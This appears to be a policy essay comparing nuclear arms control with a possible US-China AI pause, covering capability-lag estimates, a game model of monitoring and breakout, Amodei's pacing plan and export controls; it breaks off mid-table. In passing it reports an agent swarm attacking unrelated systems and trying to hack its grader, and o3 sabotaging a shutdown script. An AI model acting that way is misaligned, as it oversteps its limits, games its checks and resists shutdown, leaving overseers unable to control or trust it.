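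China may not be asking for equality, even though a follower that won't accept a freeze and a leader that won't cut to the follower's level seem to fit the parity claim. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that on the morning of the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building if the United States would cut 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do. Trump is the only source for this account, but if he is right, China would have accepted an American arsenal of about 3,000 warheads, still nearly five times its own. The association also noticed that Xi's statement for the summit left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy, though governments sometimes drop a position by no longer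 repeating it.

Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that Beijing wants a reliable ability to strike back, not equal numbers. In the 1980s, Chinese leaders judged their force sufficient once it could hit Soviet cities, and stopped building. They had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but it was then close to being an ally. After 2011 they came to see the United States as their main adversary, one whose accurate weapons could destroy much of their force and whose missile defences might stop the rest. China has since built about 320 new silos, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

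Many people in Washington read the same figures as a sprint towards parity. Zhang's account better explains the earlier pause in building, because a state that only wanted to match its rivals would not have stopped in the 1980s. It fits the present less well, because a state that wants only to retaliate also has reason to stop at some point, and nobody outside Beijing knows where that point is. Zhang thinks it depends heavily on which defences and weapons the United States builds.

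If Zhang (2026) is right, China would want limits on American missile defences in return for limiting its warheads. *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* points to Golden Dome, the American plan for a missile defence with interceptors in space, and suggests that the three leaders agree on principles before anyone negotiates numbers. The United States and the Soviet Union paired limits on offensive weapons with limits on missile defences in much the same way in 1972.

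Such a trade requires Washington to accept that it is vulnerable to China, and it isn't clear that Washington does. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Zhao (2026) describes how each side misreads the other. American officials emphasise damage limitation, which means reducing the harm that an adversary's retaliation could do, and regard it as common sense for a country with superior forces. Chinese analysts see it as preparation for fighting and winning a nuclear war. Beijing hasn't explained its own large build-up, and Americans worry that China will use its weapons to coerce its neighbours or to avoid defeat in a conventional war.

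Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements in the foreseeable future. He wants both countries to examine how their policies look to the other side and to limit competition that serves no clear purpose. These steps are modest, but the countries could take them without settling what parity means.

Some of China's reluctance has nothing to do with the size of its arsenal. Zhao (2024) reported that Chinese officials wanted China and the United States to stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. After a meeting on arms control in November 2023, China declined to hold another, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Schelling's generation had rejected the idea that politics must come first. If Beijing is sincere about putting politics first, a larger Chinese arsenal won't be enough to produce an agreement.

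The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* reports the analyst Wu's argument that China's nuclear expansion will force it to take a new approach to arms control and accept the importance of reducing nuclear risks. The organisation thinks the gap between the arsenals is still so wide that calling for a three-way treaty makes little sense. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen will be an early test of Wu's prediction.

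A third nuclear power also makes mutual vulnerability harder to define. In the Heritage Foundation paper *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, Peters (2026) argues that mutual vulnerability can't work among three peers, because any two could combine to achieve first-strike superiority over the other. That is a serious problem for missiles in silos, since two attackers have more warheads to aim at them, but less serious for submarines at sea, since having more adversaries doesn't make them easier to find. Peters concludes that the United States should abandon mutual vulnerability and rely more on missile defence, which on Zhang's account is the policy most likely to make China build more nuclear weapons.

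### What moved the outcomes

| Case | Who was ahead | The offer | What each side expected without a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, with a monopoly | International control first, American bombs last | Washington: years of monopoly. Moscow: a bomb of its own soon | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain in existing ships, the United States in capacity to build | A 5:5:3 ratio and a freeze on Pacific fortifications | Britain and Japan: to be outbuilt. Washington: that Congress would not pay | Agreement, which Japan left after demanding equality |
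| SALT I, 1972 | The Soviet Union in launchers, the United States in warheads and bombers | Unequal ceilings, with limits on missile defence | Washington: more Soviet launchers. Moscow: American missile defences | Agreement, then a demand in Congress for equal ceilings |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The Soviet Union | Zero on both sides | Moscow: American missiles minutes away. Washington: to keep deploying | Agreement, with unequal cuts |
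| Limits on China's warheads, 2026 | The United States and Russia | A three-way treaty on terms not yet specified | Beijing: a larger and safer force. Washington: two large nuclear rivals | No agreement |

Countries can reach arms control agreements without having equal numbers of weapons. They did so in 1922 and 1972, and also in 1963, when the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and both signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Parity is also not enough to produce an agreement. India and Pakistan have nuclear arsenals of similar size and can destroy each other's cities, yet they have never agreed to limit their warheads.

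Equality seems to make an agreement easier to defend at home. The Japanese navy's resentment and Senator Jackson's resolution were reactions to a visible inequality, and neither government had a simple number to cite in reply. Equality may also help an agreement last, though the INF Treaty and New START, which set equal limits, have also ended.

There is a stronger case that mutual vulnerability is necessary, at least for limits on the nuclear weapons that great powers value most. The superpowers did not cap their long-range forces until each could retaliate against the other. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty also became possible only after the superpowers were mutually vulnerable. They expect the major powers to need a shared understanding of "AI stability" before a broad agreement on AI is likely, but nobody has defined what such stability would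 involve. Countries agreed to the battleship treaty without any equivalent, but battleships could not destroy a country within hours.

Expectations explain more of the outcomes in the table than parity does. In 1922, 1972 and 1987, at least one side that was ahead on some measure feared that its position would worsen without a deal. In 1946 both sides thought that waiting favoured them. Side payments, such as limits on fortifications for Japan and on missile defence for the Soviet Union, helped to close the remaining gaps. But historians reconstruct expectations partly from what officials said afterwards, when they had a decision to justify. With only five cases, an explanation that can appeal to trends, side payments and fear will also fit almost any set of outcomes.

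For AI, this means a gap between the United States and China doesn't rule out an agreement, but disagreement about how the gap will change might. The technology moves so quickly that both governments can find evidence for whatever they hope. The leading country may think its models will soon speed up its research and extend its lead, while the country behind may think it can copy each advance within months. If they hold these beliefs, they are in the position of Truman and Stalin, unless they fear the race much more than those two did.

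The form of a limit also affects how much each side gives up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States had 10 million advanced chips and China 2 million. A freeze would keep the ratio at five to one. A common ceiling of 2 million would require the United States to give up 8 million chips and China none. A cap of 10^26 operations on any training run would be the same for both countries and take no chips from either, but the United States could still do five times as many permitted runs, or serve five times as many users. Both governments could present that cap at home as equal treatment. China would probably ask for something else as well, much as Japan did.

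## How a lead or a lag changes the time to answer cheating

The gap between two rivals also affects how long each has to respond if the other cheats. Rivals usually had years to respond to cheating on missiles, but with AI they might have months, depending partly on how far apart they are when they stop.

### Measuring the American lead

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of capability. It measures the gap between Chinese and American models on a given day by how long ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

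Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. In May, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put China's DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at building web pages. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed the same model on Epoch's index and estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to nine months.

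Gaps in test scores can look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a 2.7 per cent difference between the best American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. The number of months such a difference represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been eight points behind the best closed ones, which Epoch AI equates to four months. If progress were half as fast, the same eight points would equal eight months.

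The lag also varies by subject. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. If an agreement were mainly about cyberattacks, a general index would understate the American lead.

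A gap in chips is different from a lead or lag in AI development. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese companies make up part of the difference by copying methods and training on the outputs of American models. Epoch guesses that this makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it.

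Fewer chips also mean fewer running copies of a model. But Chinese companies give most of their models away, and outsiders can run them on their own chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. So China can be a few months behind in models and far behind in chips, but ahead in how many outsiders build on its work.

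Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government worried about cheating needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. On scaling01's trend lines, Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after that model's release, and the Chinese trend as a whole would take 11 months. These figures are longer than the backward-looking ones because the American trend is steeper, so the follower needs more time to make the same progress.

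Even a forward-looking estimate assumes that the leader keeps advancing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, talent and data, and what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. If the leader stops, the second source should gradually run out.

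### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan's model of a pause uses nearly the same division. A follower starts six months behind a leader and advances at a speed of

a + δ × gap

where a is the follower's own research and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, with u = δ × gap / a

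so u is the ratio of learning to own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research covers 3.4 points a month, and δ is 13.3 per cent. The follower starts at 16.7 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But it slows as it gets closer, because there is less left to learn. After six months, 31 points remain and its speed has fallen to 7.5 points a month. It needs about twelve months to catch up, twice its original lag.

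Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the twelve months are a forecaster's judgement, not a finding. In the model, the two figures together imply that about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning, a share nobody has measured directly. The share would be 94 per cent with a lag of four months and 58 per cent with a lag of eight.

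A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead permanently, as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own. In Gan's calibration, this pace requires less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with the 50 per cent it spends on capability research at full speed. But the lead could still shrink to almost nothing, leaving no time to respond to a surprise.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

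Suppose that both countries pause research on capabilities but continue research on safety, and the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's simulation, racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, which a mutual pause cuts to 27 per cent if it lasts one year and to 7 per cent if it lasts two. These figures assume that the first country to finish can also make the other's AI safe. Without that assumption, a two-year pause still leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

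The response window is the time the leader has to answer a secret advance before the follower catches up. The leader keeps its lead only if

time to detect the advance + time to restart < catch-up time

Data centres keep growing during the pause, because they also serve customers and safety research. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, and that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more research capacity to use. A follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

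If inspectors need six months to find a secret programme and the leader needs another two to restart, the eight-month delay is comfortably short at first, barely short enough after one year and too long after two. A government that watched only published models would see a six-month lead throughout and might feel as safe as it did at the start.

### The price of deterrence

Whether an agreement can hold also depends on what monitoring costs. Gan gives each country the following payoffs, before the cost of monitoring.

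| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

The payoffs combine the value of survival (1), the value of strategic control (4), a penalty for developing or waiting, and the chance of a catastrophe. That chance is 10 per cent if both sides pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. If both pause, for example, each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with half the control and loses 0.2 for the delay, so its payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The four outcomes rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

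Let m be the number of findings a month that monitoring would be expected to produce against a cheat, and w the response window in months. The chance that the cheat escapes detection within the window is e^(−m × w). A country that is caught ends up in a race, so compliance is at least as good as cheating when

3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

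A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But each country gains only 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and each unit of m lowers its payoff by 27, so neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for them | Can the agreement hold? |
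|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the amount required would leave each country with a lower payoff than the 1.0 it gets from racing.

Deterring cheating requires only a 32 per cent chance of detection. The simple rule for deterring cheats with missiles gives the same answer, since undetected cheating gains 0.7, being caught loses 1.5, and 0.7 / 2.2 is about 0.32. The required chance is low because a race is nearly as bad for the cheat as for its victim. But if the follower broke out anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wanted to limit that to 10 per cent would need 0.19 findings a month at the start, more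 than three times what either country would pay for. The agreement is therefore better suited to a government that trusts its rival to calculate sensibly than to one that fears a gamble.

### What moves the date

How the date changes with the inputs is more useful than the date itself. Gan doesn't present the 18.9 months as a forecast, and it shouldn't be read as one.

| Change from the main example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
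|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Learning supplies 61 per cent of the follower's progress, not 81 | 8.0 |
| Learning supplies 41 per cent | 2.5 |
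| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring helps most, because it shortens the critical window to 3.4 months and lets the agreement hold until too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for the follower to catch up. Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. A leader that let its research teams disperse during the pause would restart more slowly and so shorten the agreement.

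Shared safety research affects the window by changing the payoffs. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause carries about a third less risk if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying that reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting and monitoring slightly more worthwhile, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. This gain holds only if checking the safety research adds less than about 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring, which seems achievable if the same inspectors do both jobs.

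The rows on learning are the most worrying because they depend on a figure that can be compared with evidence. To fit a twelve-month catch-up time, Gan's calibration assumes that the follower's own research is equivalent to only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Epoch's comparison of companies suggests a figure nearer 10 per cent. In the model, a tenth of the compute produces about 32 per cent of the leader's research speed, which falls between the rows for 61 and 41 per cent learning. The agreement would then last roughly six months instead of nearly 19. The comparison is rough, since it covers a few companies and a government that meant to cheat could pool the chips of several, but pooling would shorten the window further.

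### Equal rivals have less time

In Gan's model, an AI agreement is harder to keep when the two sides are close to equal, because a follower that is close behind needs less time to overtake. Equality might still make the agreement easier to defend at home, since visible inequality made the battleship treaty and SALT I harder to defend.

If the follower has as much compute as the leader but keeps its six-month lag, it initially needs only 4.4 months to draw level, instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which the two countries would pay for at half of Gan's main price but not at the full price. If the two are also level in capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring can deter that unless a small lead is worth little. The agreement can last 12.4 months if a cheat has to get as far ahead as a full-speed programme would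 in its first 12 months, but it can't begin if six months' worth of progress is enough.

By the time the Cold War superpowers agreed to equal ceilings on their nuclear forces, each could already destroy the other after suffering an attack, so a secret advance had to be enormous to matter. Equal ceilings therefore made it easier to win support for their treaties without shortening the time to respond to cheating. Parity would work the same way for AI only if a lead had to be large before it became useful, and many people who want a pause believe that even a small lead would be useful.

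A lead in chips can partly substitute for a lead in models. If the follower learned nothing from the leader once the pause began, then at Gan's main price for monitoring, the agreement could start with the follower 11.6 months behind if it had equal compute, 7.3 months behind with half as much, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter. With a tenth, the same formula gives about three months. So the narrowing gap in test scores hurts the prospects of an agreement less than it appears to, provided that the gap in chips stays wide and the follower stops learning from the leader, both of which Beijing would resent.

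A lead can also shorten an agreement. Gan's main example assumes that each country would have half the control after a race. If the leader would have 55 per cent, the follower gets less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, so the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent it lasts until month 2.9. A wide lead gives the leader more time to answer cheating, but it may also give the follower more reason to cheat. Gan doesn't connect the two effects, so the model can't show which is stronger.

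Negotiators could try leaving the gap in capability as it is and promising the follower a more equal share of what AI produces. The battleship treaty did something similar when it allowed Japan fewer ships but froze rival bases nearby. With AI, the difficulty is keeping the promise believable after a race has started, because the follower's temptation to cheat depends on what it expects then.

Finke assumes a seven-month American lead and expects the parties' incentives to depend sensitively on its size. If the lead is shrinking, the United States has reason to want a pause soon, while it still has time to catch a cheat. China has reason to wait, because it would sign on more equal terms later.

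### How much rests on the assumptions

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Deterrence depends on these payoffs, because the leader carries out its threat to restart the race only if racing (1.0) is better for it than waiting while the follower pulls ahead (0.6).

If racing is dangerous enough, a government does better to wait than to answer cheating with a race, so its threat to race is not believable. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the simulation, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, no monitoring deters a breakout at the start. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from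 the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement barely lasts into the first month. A government that greatly fears AI may therefore strongly want a pause but be unable to enforce it by threatening to race.

The leader might cheat as well. Gan derives the follower's window but assumes that the follower has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader, however long the pause has lasted. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the date can move from 18.9 to 12.4 months. China would presumably care more about this window than the other one.

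The price of monitoring covers only resources, such as inspectors and equipment. It leaves out the loss of security from inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe, which would act like a higher price in Gan's model. At the start of the pause, the agreement can survive a price increase from 27 to as much as 47, so a loss of security equivalent to raising the price by more than about three quarters would prevent any agreement. Inspections could also speed up the follower's learning, which would shorten the window. The model assumes that every finding is true and public, so it leaves out false alarms, which would restart the race when no one had cheated.

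The game's assumption most open to challenge is that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the full 36 months still doesn't reach the top of the scale first. Once it is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts, overtakes it and reaches the top at month 39.6. So the breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful, for instance because the follower can use it for cyberattacks or to threaten the leader. If only reaching the top first matters, this follower gains little by cheating, and the time available to answer it matters much less.

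### Powell's account of shifting power

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that bargains can fail when power shifts. Even states that know each other's strength perfectly and could avoid the losses of war by settling may fight, because a state that is growing stronger can't commit itself to be generous later. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while its own chances are still good.

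A simplified example shows how a fast shift in power can lead to war when a slower one would not. States A and B divide something worth 1 a year, and each values a year at 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 1, so war is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to A. If A's chances will drop to 50 per cent next year, the most B can credibly offer is everything this year and, from then on, the equivalent of what A could get by fighting later. This offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 4.6, which is less than 6, so A fights. If A's chances will drop only to 68 per cent, the offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × (6.8 − 1) = 6.2, and the two can settle.

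Gan points out that, unlike in Powell's account, the visible gap stays fixed during an AI pause while the hidden ability to break out grows. That makes the problem harder to notice, but it doesn't remove the difficulty Powell describes. The follower can't credibly promise never to use its growing ability to overtake the leader, so the leader may prefer to end the pause early, while it is still safely ahead.

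The agreement could end even earlier if both governments expect it to fail. Gan solves the game separately at each review date, with no renewals or renegotiation. But if both governments can calculate that the agreement will fail at month 18.9, each has reason to prepare for the race before then, and to suspect the other of doing so. Restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on neither side knowing which round is the last. In practice nobody could calculate the date so exactly, and that uncertainty might help sustain the agreement.

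One remedy is a shorter pause with a fixed end. If the pause lasted 25 months instead of 36, only about six months would remain at month 18.9. The follower would need almost seven to catch up, so cheating could narrow the gap but not close it before the leader restarted on schedule. This pause would be much shorter than the five years in Plan A.

For anything longer, the parties would need to slow the growth in compute that the model assumes. If neither country's stock of chips grew, a secret programme launched in the third year would have no more computing power than one launched in the first month, and the window would stop shrinking unless better algorithms leaked in from outside the agreement. But the freeze would hold the follower at the same fraction of the leader's chips for as long as the pause lasted, and a gap in chip numbers is the kind of simple, visible inequality that opponents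 of an agreement find easiest to attack.

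## Restraint as part of competition between states

A government may accept a limit on its own AI programme because it expects to compete better with the limit than without it. Rivals in the Cold War often reasoned this way, and so do many people who now want the United States to slow down.

### What a competitor can gain from restraint

A state that is ahead may accept limits to preserve its lead. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, defended the Limited Test Ban Treaty before the Senate partly by arguing that it would prolong American technical superiority. Soviet scientists could no longer test large weapons in the atmosphere, so they would learn more slowly. A state leading in AI could hope for a similar result if its rival slowed down too.

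A state that is behind may support restraint to gain time. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain stopped later that year, without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest in history. President Kennedy concluded that Soviet scientists had been preparing while Soviet diplomats negotiated.

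States can also use restraint to keep their rivalry out of its most dangerous area. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not restrict land-based missiles. An AI equivalent might forbid fully automated AI research while companies continued to compete on products, chips and robots.

Each side can learn about the other even from talks that limit nothing. During the SALT negotiations, American delegates described Soviet missiles in such detail that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, asked them not to do so in front of his civilian colleagues. Governments could similarly learn from talks about AI which dangers the other side takes seriously and how well it understands its own companies.

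Each of these motives gives the other side grounds for suspicion. A leader that offers a freeze may be trying to protect its lead, and a follower that accepts one may be preparing to overtake. But the two states can agree to a limit for different reasons, as long as each thinks the limit serves its interests.

### Slowing down within the American lead

The most prominent case for restraint by the leading side is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried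 to hack the program that graded it. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

In his view, slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

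His plan has three steps, which could overlap. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

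In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes the international step as coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. He also proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

That fear limits how much he would let the United States slow down alone. As Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. A simple model shows why. Suppose that the American lead equals L months of progress at the old American pace. American companies slow to a fraction r of that pace, and Chinese companies advance at a fraction v of it, with v greater than r. China draws level after L / (v − r) months, and by then the slowdown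 has gained

L × (1 − r) / (v − r) months

If China advances at the old American pace (v = 1), the time gained equals the American lead, L, however much the United States slows, so a seven-month lead gains seven months. If export controls hold China to four fifths of that pace and the United States runs at half speed, the same lead gains almost 12 months. This helps explain why Amodei combines restraint with export controls, though the gain is still just short of the year or two he hopes for.

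Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, thinks this is nowhere near enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

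A one-sided pause would be a believable signal because it requires a large sacrifice. But it would also use up the lead, leaving less time for slow development if the talks failed. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how long alignment research will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate. If Lifland is even roughly right, though, Amodei's first two steps are not enough without the third, which is the hardest.

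Karpf raises a different objection to the evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that supervisors inside banks are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this objection but does less to reassure China, which has no particular reason to trust American evaluators who report that American companies have slowed down.

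### The case for refusing agreements

Dodge and Hochberg, in their July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, oppose any such coordination. They start from the premise that American and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds. China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They also expect Beijing to cheat and doubt that anyone could verify its compliance.

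Their alternative is for the United States to deny China the inputs to AI and develop its own models as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten.

One neglected argument from the Cold War is that a state that keeps an agreement stops learning about the weapons it has given up, while a state that cheats keeps learning. The honest side can therefore fall behind in knowledge as well as in numbers. This fits the history of germ weapons quite well, since the United States ended its offensive programme while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own.

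The Atoms for Peace example is less convincing. Some of the technology the programme shared and the people it trained ended up in nuclear weapons projects, which is a good reason to be careful with agreements to share technology. But a cap on training compute doesn't require anyone to share technology.

Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence poses the biggest difficulty for their argument. They report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 test runs when researchers had not explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, and they conclude that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". If so, an American company that moves as quickly as possible could lose control of its own system, and keeping chips from China would not prevent that.

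The need for speed is also questionable. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if the United States paces its development misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the imaginary Soviet missile lead of the late 1950s. The comparison is fair for chips, where the American advantage is very large, but less reassuring for models, where a lead of several months could disappear during a long slowdown.

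### What China says it wants

Dodge and Hochberg write confidently about Beijing's intentions, but China has published its own position in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023. The *Initiative* claims equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains. These objections are obviously aimed at American chip controls.

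In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and released a plan for international cooperation on AI. Dodge and Hochberg see the organization as an attempt to compete with Western safety institutes under rules Beijing writes. China presents it as a way to give all countries a voice and a share of the benefits, and it could be both.

China's statements on security are more specific about dangers than about remedies. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes an official Chinese paper from 2021 that warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" from military AI. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese government wrote that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that humans must keep control of the technology.

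China's government is equally open about its wish to compete. In its latest five-year plan, it urges the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". At a Communist Party Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI, including in advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic official, cited Xi's remarks in testimony to the US Senate as evidence that the party knows where it is behind and is mobilising vast resources to catch up and overtake.

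Some Chinese scholars have gone further than their government on safety. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang and Western colleagues said in a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement, and it may be the most promising common ground. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, complained in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were hindering efforts to manage AI's risks just as the science was advancing.

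However, scholars can't commit their government. None of the official texts described here offers a cap on training compute or access for inspectors, but they also don't show that China would refuse both. China's demand for equal rights suggests that it would find it hard to sign an agreement that openly left it in second place.

### Export controls as leverage and as a source of doubt

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Anthropic says the controls have helped protect democracies' substantial lead in compute, and it wants the United States and its allies to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. On this view, the main purpose of the controls is to keep China behind.

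In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose using that power to bargain. They think China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should therefore be prepared to throttle China's AI development, most obviously through chip controls, and use the threat to obtain a deal that slows both countries.

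A threat like this helps only if it brings the two sides' expectations closer together. Suppose China expects a race to give it 45 per cent of the two countries' combined AI strength, while the United States expects China to get 30 per cent. Each would give up as much as 5 points to avoid the race. China wants at least 40 per cent and the United States offers at most 35, so there is no deal. If the threat lowers China's expectation to 33 and the American one to 25, China will accept 28 and the United States will offer up to 30, so they can agree. But if the expectations fall to 38 and 23, China will want at least 33 and the United States will offer at most 28, so there is still no deal.

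The leverage may not last either. Rhodium Group's December 2026 study, *Recursive Self-Denial*, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates the American advantage in 2030 under two policies.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
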